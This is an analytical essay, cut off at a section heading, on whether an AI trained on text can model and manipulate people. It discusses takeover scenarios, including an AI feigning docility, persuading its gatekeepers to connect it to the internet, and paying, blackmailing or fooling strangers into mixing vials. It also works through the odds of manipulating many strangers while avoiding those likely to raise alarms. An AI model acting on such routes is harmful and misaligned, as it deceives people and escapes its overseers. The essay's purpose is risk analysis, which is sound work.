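# Does an AI need to observe people in the real world to model and manipulate them?

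## The claim that an AI must observe people to manipulate them

Participants in the debate over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an AI needs first-hand experience of people before it can manipulate them. The debate centres on language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of text and can then write, answer questions and hold conversations. They are trained mostly on text. Some sceptics of catastrophe think that text alone cannot produce a capable manipulator, because most of what matters about people is never written down and a system would have to learn it by dealing with them. Their opponents answer that the internet already records a vast amount of human behaviour, or that chatting with users supplies the missing experience without a body.

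Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through any communication short of force. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, often against their interests.

The question matters because in many accounts of catastrophe the AI gains power through people. The best-known account is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which lists "social manipulation" among six abilities that would help a machine take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, the other five are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, hacking, technological research and economic production. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In his scenario, researchers build a system that becomes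 good at improving itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be docile, and finally acts openly. It would use social manipulation mainly in the secret phase. If it were confined to an isolated computer, it might talk its gatekeepers into connecting it to the internet, and once out it might recruit people to do the physical work. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes the corresponding premise that the machine would be clever enough, and physically able, to take control of everything on earth that it could use, people among them.

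AI that is good at persuasion could also do harm without any takeover. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay, argues that persuasive AI poses risks somewhat different from those in the usual scenario of a power-seeking AI. Its author was unsure, though, whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat or as one of many factors in how the world changes.

Bostrom foresaw part of the sceptics' reply. He wrote that people tend to imagine a clever machine as a nerd, with book learning and no social sense. He thought this picture was misleading for a mature system, since a machine good enough at AI research could build itself whatever social skills it lacked. But skill at designing learning programs does not supply the facts about people that such a program would have to learn, so a sceptic will ask where the machine would get them.

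### Lee's objection, from 2014 to 2026

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has a master's degree in computer science, has made this kind of objection for more than a decade. An early version appeared in a Vox article, which the trade magazine Electronic Design summarised and quoted in *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014). According to the summary, Lee gives five reasons why machines will not rule the world, and two of them concern people.

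One argument is about knowledge. Lee imagined locking a brilliant English speaker in a room with stacks of books about the Chinese language. He argued that the reader would never become fluent without talking to Chinese speakers and learning the subtle shades of meaning and social conventions from them. He drew a general lesson: "Most of the information you need to solve hard problems isn't written down anywhere." Language models have since become fluent in Chinese by training mostly on text, though Lee used fluency only as an illustration.

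Lee's other argument is that relationships matter more than intelligence for gaining power. He cited recent American presidents as evidence that scientists, philosophers and chess prodigies do not run societies. He argued that any plausible plan for taking over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people, and he saw no reason why a computer would be better than a human scientist at enlisting them in an evil plot. This differs from the argument about Chinese because a newcomer to a village could come to understand everybody there and still have nobody who would do her a favour.

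Lee gave the fullest statement of the claim in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in his newsletter, Understanding AI, in November 2023. He began with chess, where the best program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, had 2839. Lee thought this gap had misled people. Chess has simple, deterministic rules and hides nothing from the players, so more computing power and better algorithms always help, but most important tasks depend at least as much on knowledge. A student who reached the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks would not gain a superhuman grasp of it by reading 180 more, because they would contain little she did not already know. Lee expected AI systems to level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason.

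Beyond that frontier, he argued, people learn by trial and error. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Generals find out in battle which of their assumptions were wrong, and start-up companies build a rough product early because only real customers can show whether they want it. Such learning is "slow and usually requires a lot of help from other people". Lee had made this point about nanotechnology to Bostrom in an interview that October. Bostrom agreed that testing was a challenge, but said a smarter designer could search the possible designs for one that tolerates uncertainty, as a Lego brick clicks into place without anyone measuring it. Neither man was discussing manipulation, but Bostrom's reply applies there too. A manipulator who knows little about a target can choose an approach that works on many kinds of people, such as money or flattery, instead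 of one that depends on understanding the target exactly.

The essay closes with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because the knowledge it needed was scattered across the economy. Lee thinks that people who expect one machine to dominate the world repeat the planners' mistake. He wrote that much economically significant knowledge is in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations, not in any public data set.

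Lee came closest to discussing manipulation in the comments under the essay on Understanding AI. One reply, evidently his because it uses his label "singularists" for believers in a takeover, rejects the idea that an AI could have a persuasion superpower. According to the reply, this idea misunderstands how persuasion works. People are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and feel connected to him, and talking face to face works better than the telephone, which works better than text. An AI "starts off with no friends" and cannot meet anyone, so it would be at a huge disadvantage. The reply offers no data for this ranking, and experiments would be needed to show how large the disadvantage is in practice.

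Another reader asked what would stop an AI from persuading the people who hold the scattered knowledge to share it. The reply, apparently also from Lee, was that an AI could do this, but not much faster than a human could. Some of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words. And if a stranger started asking many employees of one company oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice and tell its staff not to talk. The reader was unconvinced and asked whether large organisations had really proved so good at resisting phishing.

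In the comments under another of his essays on Understanding AI, Lee seems to have applied the same reasoning to an AI with a trillion dollars that wants an army. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would also need skilled workers, who would work out what they were building, and some of them would tell the government. Readers replied with cases in which nobody has to be persuaded. A remote worker can earn money online and use it to hire people in cities she never visits. A hostile program inside a mapping service could send drivers wherever it liked, because they already follow its directions. The response to the mapping example accepted that it was a good one but expressed doubt that anyone could get from causing traffic jams to world domination.

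The most recent version of this argument is about industry. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI-testing organisation METR, thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years, a figure Clark also reported in *Import AI 462* (June 2026). Part of Lee's case was again tacit knowledge. He said that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a given machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on that work, since automating it is profitable, and that a generally capable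 system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment. Both replies also apply to knowledge of people. An AI's training may already include experience that others gathered, or the system may quickly gather its own.

Like Lee, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski suspects that a machine would have to learn at a human pace. His Idle Words talk *Superintelligence* lists the beliefs behind the fear of superintelligence. One is that an electronic mind could redesign itself without having to relearn everything on a human timescale, which would include long conversations with human tutors.

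### The argument in four premises

Lee's subject throughout is takeover, to which manipulation is only one route, and he never presented these points as a single argument about manipulation. The reconstruction below sets out in order what a sceptic would have to believe to conclude that a system that has only read about people cannot manipulate them well and cannot soon learn to.

| Premise | Nearest thing in Lee's writing |
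|---|---|
| 1. Manipulating people takes an accurate model of how they respond. | Nothing direct. He explains persuasion by trust and personal connection. |
| 2. Most of that knowledge is not written down. | Most information for solving "hard problems" is unwritten, in the Vox article that Electronic Design summarised. Social conventions are his example. |
| 3. What is not written down can be learned only by observing or dealing with people. | The reader of Chinese needs Chinese speakers; and, in a reply on Understanding AI, only interaction with the external world produces new knowledge. |
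| 4. That learning is slow and needs people's cooperation. | Trial and error is slow and takes help, in the 2023 essay on Understanding AI. His examples are battles, prototypes and products. |

So Lee states general versions of the last three premises, but not the first. Even these need adjusting to apply to manipulation. His remark about new knowledge concerns things no human has yet discovered, but a manipulator mostly needs things many people already know, such as what gets a clerk to approve a form without checking it closely.

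The claim that most knowledge about people is unwritten is also too weak to show that an AI must observe them. Even if nearly all of it were unwritten, the small written part could be enough for a particular deception. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that manipulation depends on the unwritten knowledge.

"Not written down" also covers several different situations. A shopkeeper's sense of when a customer is about to walk out may exist only in the shopkeeper's head. A supermarket's purchase records are written down, but outsiders cannot see them. A system that lacks those records needs access to a file and does not need to watch anybody shop. Lee's scattered knowledge of 2023 includes both kinds, since he speaks of brains and of private databases. Other knowledge has never been stated, but a careful reader could infer it from what people did write. The third premise depends a good deal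 on how much of this knowledge there is.

Without the fourth premise, the argument supports only the conclusion that reading is not enough. That is little comfort if a system could learn the rest from a week of conversations with strangers. What matters for safety is the further conclusion, which depends on the fourth premise, that learning the rest would take long enough and involve enough people for someone to notice.

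Lee's point about trust would be wrong if people turn out to trust machines readily, but evidence about what an AI system knows does not settle it. If the point is true, it would apply even to a system with a perfect model of everyone alive.

### How a language model is trained

Lee's locked room resembles pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, more than it resembles the later stages. In pretraining, developers collect a huge body of text, mostly from the internet, books and computer code, and cut it into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it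 was 0.01. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and moves on to more text.

Lee's 2023 essay on Understanding AI describes Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's researchers concluded that when a model's size doubles, its training text should double too. Lee took such results as support for his view that computing power is of limited use to a system without enough data to learn from.

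Although this procedure doesn't refer to people, people wrote most of the text, often about one another. A program predicting a customer's answer to a rude letter therefore does better if it has learned something about how customers react to rudeness. A system's model of people is whatever in the system allows it to predict what they will think, say or do, even if it doesn't resemble a psychological theory.

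Developers then post-train the model. They show it examples of good answers, have people or other programs rate the answers it produces, and reward it for, say, solving a problem correctly. When the raters are people, the model is already learning from human reactions to its own words, though in a limited way. A rater who prefers one answer to another shows what people like to read, which is poor evidence of what would make them change their vote or hand over a password. When the public later uses the model, every conversation contains people's reactions to its words, and the model can adapt to them during that conversation. Its parameters normally don't change unless developers use the records for further training.

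### Distinctions that the argument blurs

Suppose a health service wants more people to get a flu vaccination and has a model that can predict how residents will respond to a letter. The service might want to know how many people in the town will come, which is a group-level prediction, or whether Mrs Jones of 14 Mill Road will come, which is an individual-level prediction. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A forecast that 40 percent will come can be exactly right even if the forecaster doesn't know which residents will. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge applies most strongly to the individual prediction, because Mrs Jones's reasons may be known only to her and her sister.

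Residents may also tell a survey that they intend to come and then stay at home. Text contains a lot of what people say, including about their own actions, but a system that predicts their answers well may still be wrong about their behaviour. Lee's example of the start-up company relies on this difference, since customers who praise an idea do not always buy the product.

Predicting behaviour is also different from changing it. Past records might show that retired teachers nearly always have the vaccination. This helps the service forecast who will come, but not choose a letter, since retired teachers would come anyway. To influence people, the service has to estimate the difference between the proportion of residents who would come after letter A and the proportion of the same residents who would come after letter B. Ordinary records show only one of these outcomes for any given person,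 so researchers who want to measure a message's effect run experiments that randomly select who receives it.

"Observing people" can mean three ways of getting evidence. A passive record is data that the system did not cause and cannot steer, such as posts, books, videos and logs. In interaction, the system acts on people and sees how they respond, whether by chat or in person. Physical observation means sensing people's bodies and surroundings, directly or through devices. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a street camera observes people physically but can't ask them anything, and a chatbot can talk with a million people without seeing a face. Lee's example of the Chinese speakers requires interaction but not a body, since the prisoner in the room could learn a great deal through letters pushed under the door. His remark about face-to-face conversation does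 require physical presence, but for earning trust rather than for learning. A sceptic who says that an AI must observe people in the real world needs to specify which of these they mean, because it is much easier to defend the claim that reading cannot replace interaction than the claim that chat cannot replace a body.

### How accurate a model does manipulation need?

Lee assumes without saying so that manipulating people requires an accurate model of how they respond. Whether this is true depends on the manipulator's goal.

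An advertiser can profit without understanding any individual buyer, as long as it knows that its advertisement raises average sales. Suppose it shows an advertisement to a million people and the share who buy rises from 2 to 3 percent, which is 10,000 extra sales. If each sale brings in 20 dollars before advertising costs and each showing costs 5 cents, the advertiser spends 50,000 dollars and takes in an extra 200,000. It would break even at a rise of only a quarter of a percentage point. Assuming that the advertisement put nobody off, it made no difference to 99 in every 100 people who saw it. AI systems already persuade people in this way. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, describes systems that can persuade people to buy products, watch videos and click on search results, and adds that systems may persuade in practice even when nobody designed them to.

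Manipulating one particular official, such as the only person who can sign a certain permit or the gatekeeper of Bostrom's confined machine, requires a more reliable method. Raising the chance of success from 2 to 3 percent made the advertiser rich, but it is nearly worthless here because the method still fails 97 times in 100 and there may be no second attempt. The manipulator needs to know what this official wants and fears, whom she trusts, and what would make her suspicious. Much of that is likely to be unwritten or private, so the sceptic's premise looks sound for this goal. However, the manipulator can also learn from the official's replies, and a gatekeeper who talks with the machine every day gives it information about herself.

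Many schemes fall between these extremes because they need a person's help, but almost anyone will do. Bostrom's book retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI needs to find only one person on the internet it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing some vials that arrive by post. If the AI asks 500 strangers and each independently has a 1 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. A crude model of people is therefore enough, provided that failed attempts have no consequences for the AI.

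Lee effectively denies that proviso in the remarks about suspicious employees and officials. Suppose that every stranger who refuses has some chance of raising an alarm that ends the scheme. If that chance is also 1 percent, the manipulator finds a helper before the alarm about half the time, however many strangers there are to try. If it is 10 percent, the manipulator succeeds only about 9 percent of the time. Better knowledge of people would then be useful chiefly for identifying the strangers who would raise the alarm, so that the manipulator could avoid them.

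The demand is highest when a plan needs many particular people in turn. If a plan requires the signatures of twenty officials, and a manipulator has a 90 percent chance of winning over each one, the chance of getting all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Lee's takeover plot involves thousands of cooperating people and would be hopeless if each had to be a particular person, but most of them need not be, and they need not know what they are cooperating with. If a worker declines an ordinary-looking job, the manipulator can offer it to another applicant. It has to win over as individuals only the few people whom nobody else can replace.

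## What text alone can teach about human life

The second premise is that most of the knowledge a manipulator needs is unwritten. People who reject this premise can accept that hardly anyone has stated this knowledge outright. They argue that a careful reader can still infer much of it from text, because what writers wanted, feared and misunderstood affected the words they chose.

### Why prediction rewards a model of people

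Suppose a training text includes a family quarrel. Ruth has learned from the bank that her brother Daniel emptied their mother's account, but Daniel doesn't know that she knows. She asks whether he has touched the money, and the next word in the text is his answer.

A model that has learned only grammar and common phrases may give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. A model that also represents what Daniel wants (to keep the theft quiet) and what he believes (that he can) might give "no" 0.9. If he lies and says "no", the penalty is 0.69 for the first model and 0.11 for the second. Later Ruth puts the bank statement on the table and asks again. A denial is now much less likely, because Daniel's beliefs have changed, but a rule such as "people deny taking money" would still predict one. To predict both answers well, a model needs something inside it that changes when Daniel finds out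 what Ruth knows.

Nobody programs a language model to keep track of who knows what. Training favours this ability because it slightly reduces prediction error on text about quarrels. Memorising the words would work just as well if there were only one quarrel, but the training text contains millions of different ones from novels, forums and court transcripts, and memorised words are little help in predicting the next. It helps more to learn what quarrels have in common, which is that people want things, believe things and speak accordingly.

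Yudkowsky, who invented the scenario with the vials, takes this argument further by pointing out that language models learn to predict people, which is harder than imitating them. A woman can make up any nonsense word she likes, but a system would have to know her extraordinarily well to guess her next one from her old posts. Predicting the mistakes that a particular person makes without trying also takes knowledge of that person. He concludes that the task keeps getting harder beyond the level of human ability. He cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a system which learns to predict text is learning to predict the causes of which the text is only a shadow.

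The website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, has a page called *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* It describes a system that has read nothing later than 1601 and must predict what Tycho Brahe will write in his journal each night about the position of Mars. Brahe never worked out how planets move, but the system would predict better if some part of it did, because the regularity is in his numbers. A diary may similarly show that its owner calls her ex-husband whenever she has lost an argument at work, even though she has never noticed the pattern. A system may therefore be able to learn things from people's writing that nobody could put into words.

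All this shows that training rewards a system for modelling people, but not that any actual system learns to do so. One critic who replied to Yudkowsky online pointed out that having every incentive to predict lottery numbers doesn't mean people can. Another described a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, though a player who ignores it and guesses still wins a third of the time. Likewise, a system may achieve a low penalty on text through something much simpler than insight into the writer.

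There are real cases of this. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes in a note that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies fail to apply Newton's mechanics. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes how BERT, an early Google language model, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When other researchers rewrote the questions so that the wording no longer gave away the answers, BERT's score fell to chance. Predicting text also only occasionally gives a system an incentive to model people, since even in a quarrel grammar and topic determine most of the words, and only a few depend on what Daniel believes. The argument from prediction explains how reading could produce a model of people, but finding out whether it has done so in a particular system takes experiments.

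### The alien message and the octopus

How much could an ideal reader infer? Two well-known thought experiments pull in opposite directions.

In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, very intelligent people have very little data to work with. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, for about a month and a half, sending 4,194,304 bits, roughly the plain text of one novel. Scientists study the signal for ten years before a second instalment arrives. It fits one of their leading theories, that each instalment is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. From later pictures they conclude that the senders are slow and rather stupid, and that our universe is probably a simulation on one of their computers. People then persuade the senders to connect humanity to their internet, and humanity escapes. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used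 his evidence far less efficiently than possible. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching webcam video of a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

The story assumes that the observers have an enormous amount of time to think about each bit, and that simple laws produced the data. The conclusion depends on the second assumption, because no amount of thinking would get anything out of random flickering. A small sample can reveal a lot about falling apples because a few equations govern them all. But whether a particular clerk will approve a form without checking it depends on her training, her manager and whether the office had an audit last month, and no short list of equations determines the outcome. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with, so even a brilliant reader can't deduce the audit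 from text that the audit did not affect.

The story also gives less support to the idea of learning by observation alone than its reputation suggests. Its psychologists start by theorising about how the senders evolved, but humanity persuades the senders only after the senders have explained how to signal back. Learning about them and persuading them takes thirty minutes for the senders, which is more than three million years for the humans. So the humans do interact with their targets before manipulating them. They succeed because they think so much faster, which makes the story a better argument against the fourth premise, that such learning is slow, than against the second.

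*Limits to Learning*, an online essay, argues the opposite, that a shortage of data limits any mind, however fast it thinks. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days, but it could generate unlimited practice games against itself. Nobody can do that with reality, so a machine attempting something unprecedented would have to gather data "by trying and conspicuously failing". The essay mentions European explorers who starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how the Inuit hunted, dressed and built shelters. But the Inuit already had that knowledge, and the essay itself says that copying is far easier than discovery and compares the pretraining of language models to copying. Its argument is therefore stronger for a machine that needs new science than for one that needs to know how people react to flattery.

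In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the learner has plenty of text but no view of the world. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it spots statistical patterns well and in time predicts B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts and asks for comments. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends the sort of praise B used to send, and A may well accept it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus cannot help.

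Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. By that definition, it is easy to conclude that the octopus, which has only had the expressions, has not learned their meanings. Their prediction that it would also fail to help with the bear needs a further assumption. They argue that people always have new things to say, so a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. That assumption has not held up well. When they typed the plea about the bear into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible answers to such pleas, including new ones that a list of memorised pairs could not cover.

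That doesn't refute their thesis about meaning. Their argument exempts systems that learn from more than text, and modern chatbots also learn from human ratings and often pictures. But it suggests they were wrong to treat the amount of text as irrelevant. Their octopus can listen for as long as it likes, but it can't learn about bears from two islanders who never mention them. A language model has read what thousands of hikers, hunters and park rangers wrote about bears.

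Before the bear appears, the octopus deceives A without understanding a word, because she assumes she is talking to B and supplies the meaning herself. Bender and Koller recall that people became attached even to ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s. A sceptic therefore cannot conclude that a system is unable to manipulate people just because it does not understand them. The octopus's weakness would show only if the manipulation depended on some fact about A's situation that her messages did not reveal.

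### Learning Chinese by reading

Language models have learned to write fluent Chinese almost entirely by reading. This is in effect a real-world test of Lee's view that an English speaker locked in a room with books about Chinese would never become fluent. Bender and Koller cite a similar argument by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that a person who knew no Chinese couldn't learn what the words mean from a Chinese dictionary. They also cite an experiment by Patricia Kuhl in which infants learning English came to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

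Lee could reply that his prisoner only had works about the language, while the models' training text includes forum threads, interviews, film dialogue and complaints to shops, in which Chinese speakers tease, apologise and save face. These are records of the very conversations that he said the prisoner needed. This is a fair defence of his point about textbooks, but it gives up his more general one. The subtle shades of meaning were recorded after all, though not as rules, and the models learned them from text without taking part in any of the conversations.

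The models are also trained on far more text than any prisoner could read. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years, or about 250 lifetimes, to read the text used to train GPT-3. Lee may therefore still be right about human readers. Children need far less language than the models do, probably in part because other people point at things, answer them and correct them. Interaction seems to be an efficient way to learn a language, but not the only way.

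It is less clear how far this carries over to other knowledge of people, because Chinese is close to an ideal case for learning from text. The skill is producing sentences, and there are billions of examples to learn from. There is no comparable record of how people behave in other situations, such as when a stranger comes to the door.

Bender and Koller faced a similar puzzle in 2020 over programs that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They wrote that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their thesis, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If a system trained only on text turns out to be good at manipulation, a sceptic has the same choice. She can concede that the system learned about people by reading, or she can say that manipulation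 takes less understanding than she had thought, but the system is no less dangerous either way.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

Studying people who have never seen can help test how far language can replace one kind of experience. The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but believe that "yellow" described their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people took part online. Participants ordered cards with animals' names by size and by height, and sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

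The blind and sighted groups' sorting patterns had a correlation of 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean identical patterns and 0 no relation. The groups' average size rankings were nearly the same, and 15 of the 20 blind participants knew that elephants are bigger than rhinos. However, individual blind participants ranked size much less reliably. Their rankings agreed with the online group's 50 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for sighted participants, and only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be larger than cows.

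Blind participants differed most from sighted ones on the colour of animals, even though sighted people described colours in a word or two and struggled to describe shapes. The researchers had expected the reverse if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. The pattern of errors suggested that blind participants were instead inferring an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. Half of them thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked to pick the odd one out in shape among a wolf, a gorilla and a bear, most sighted people chose the wolf, and most blind people chose the gorilla. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most sighted ones said they have skin, because the scales are too fine to see.

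So the blind participants had learned a theory of animals from language and used it to work out things that nobody had told them. This supports the view that a reader can infer much more than the text states. The colour result shows a limit to such inference, because knowing that an animal is a mammal doesn't tell you whether it is white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) replied by analysing large collections of text to examine whether sighted people's language conveys the colours of animals. It may not, since few people mention what everyone can see. In that case, a fact can be missing from text because it is too obvious to write down, even though it would take only a word.

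Blind people may also know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, a 2025 study, describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants correctly named the colours of fruit and vegetables but ignored colour when sorting them into groups. Blind people can also touch, hear and talk to the people around them, so they don't learn from text alone. Their case shows that language and inference can make up for much of one missing sense, but it doesn't show what happens to a learner with no senses at all.

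### Sensory and bodily concepts in language models

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine an explorer who finds a planet whose inhabitants have gone and left only an archive of text, and ask how much she could learn about what they saw and heard. To investigate, they tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described two stimuli in writing, for example two colours by their computer codes, gave three sample ratings from real people and asked for a similarity score between 0 and 1. They averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with human judgements.

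The best model's correlation with people was 0.92 for musical pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. The lower figure for consonants is not necessarily a failure, because two halves of the human raters agreed with each other at only 0.46 on consonants, compared with 0.90 on pitch. GPT-4 also treated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do, and when the questions were in Russian it separated light blue from dark blue, as Russian speakers do. Some of this may come from reading about perception, since textbooks explain octaves and colour wheels, and GPT-4's explanations of its pitch ratings mentioned octaves and harmonic ratios. The source of this knowledge doesn't matter to someone who wants to predict people.

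Xu and colleagues tested a much wider range of concepts. They used about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measure qualities not directly related to the body, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a word is. Six measure how strongly people experience the thing through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the legs, hands or mouth. Two OpenAI models and two Google models rated the same words under the same instructions. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence that a model fell short of that level of agreement.

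| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly bodily (7 scales) | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 succeeded on any of the bodily scales. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports how closely the models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings. The correlations exceeded 0.90 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when rating pleasantness, but were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4 when rating how much a concept involves the feet and legs.

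GPT-4's training included images, and Xu and colleagues think these helped. Its ratings of how visual a concept is had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against 0.27 for GPT-3.5. For how easy a word is to picture, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.26. The more closely a scale was tied to vision in people's ratings, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. It also improved on touch, which suggests that learning through one sense can help with another. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, and attributed it to richer text. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, a later model built to handle sound as well as pictures.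 None of these studies could compare two models that differed only in whether they were trained on images, so the evidence that images help is only suggestive, and it gives little idea of how much they help.

A small amount of further training can close part of the bodily gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained the small model GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings of 2,358 words. They then tested it on 1,572 words, comparing which words the model's ratings placed close together with which words people's ratings did. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised the English correlation to 0.58. Ratings of some words can't teach a model how the body is involved with all the others, so much of the information was probably already in GPT-4o-mini, from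 text or pictures, and the extra training drew it out. But training the model on questions and answers about sensory experience, instead of on ratings, hardly improved its ratings.

A similar gap appears when nobody tells the model what to look for. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 language models to list properties of abstract concepts, a task on which people tend to mention feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. The models differed greatly and consistently from people in how they tied the concepts to such experience. Yet the paper also found evidence, inside Google's Gemma models, of features related to sensation and movement, inner states and social life. Like the blind participants who knew that bananas are yellow but sorted the fruit without regard to colour, these models may have information that they don't use spontaneously.

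The scales on which text-trained models do well are the more useful ones for a manipulator. A fraudster gains more from knowing which words people find frightening or flattering than from knowing how much they experience a concept with their feet. But the ratings are averages for single words. A system could know that most people find "eviction" unpleasant without knowing what a particular tenant will do when she gets an eviction letter.

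### The case for embodied experience

Many philosophers and psychologists would say such tests miss what matters. According to theories of grounded cognition, reviewed in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025), concepts get their meaning from perception, action and feeling, and from the situations in which people use them. Someone who understands "heavy" can draw on the memory of lifting things. *Language writ large* (2025) points out that language models have no senses or limbs with which to connect a word to the thing it refers to, and says their apparent understanding may come from regularities in language that appear at a very large scale.

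In *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter on the fiction of Ted Chiang, the philosopher Catherine Stinson argues that general intelligence would need several senses and the ability to act physically and socially, much as a child learns the word "cup" by drinking from one. She quotes a Chiang character who concludes, after years of raising digital creatures, that "experience is algorithmically incompressible". Data are incompressible if no shorter description would reproduce them. The character means that common sense which takes a person twenty years to acquire would take a machine twenty years too. Stinson applies this to the fear of a machine takeover, arguing that a machine would need social and emotional intelligence, and a continuous supply of data about people, to manipulate them into serving it.

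This is nearly the reverse of *That Alien Message*, in which a few megabytes are enough to infer a whole universe. Physics compresses well. Human life surely compresses less, but the fluency of language models in Chinese suggests that it compresses more than Chiang's character allows, at least for a machine that can read what millions of people wrote about their own twenty years of experience. A manipulator also needs only the parts of people's experience that affect what they do.

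*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposes testing whether grounding matters by comparing systems with and without it. If they show no measurable difference, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question at hand. The ratings of Xu and colleagues do show differences, mainly in sensation and movement, where the theory predicts them. Someone who believes in embodiment can reasonably expect these differences to matter most in situations that involve reading people's bodies, as when an interrogator notices that a suspect is about to give in, or a salesman sees a customer reach for her purse.

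The theory's prediction is less clear for manipulation by text, where neither side sees the other. Even in an email, a tired or frightened person makes different decisions from a calm one, and someone who has never been tired might misjudge her. But in the earlier version of their study, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings for sensations inside the body were as close to individual people's ratings as those people's ratings were to one another.

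## What online text and social media leave out

The text that models read has large gaps, which sceptics can cite to defend the second premise. Most people post little, many describe themselves inaccurately, and hardly anyone writes down what goes on at home or at work. More text would fill some of these gaps. Others need a different kind of recording, such as video, purchase records or phone location data, which a system can study without meeting anyone because somebody else has already done the observing. The gaps support the sceptics' conclusion only where the system would have to deal with people itself, because nothing but live contact would fill them.

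### People who don't post

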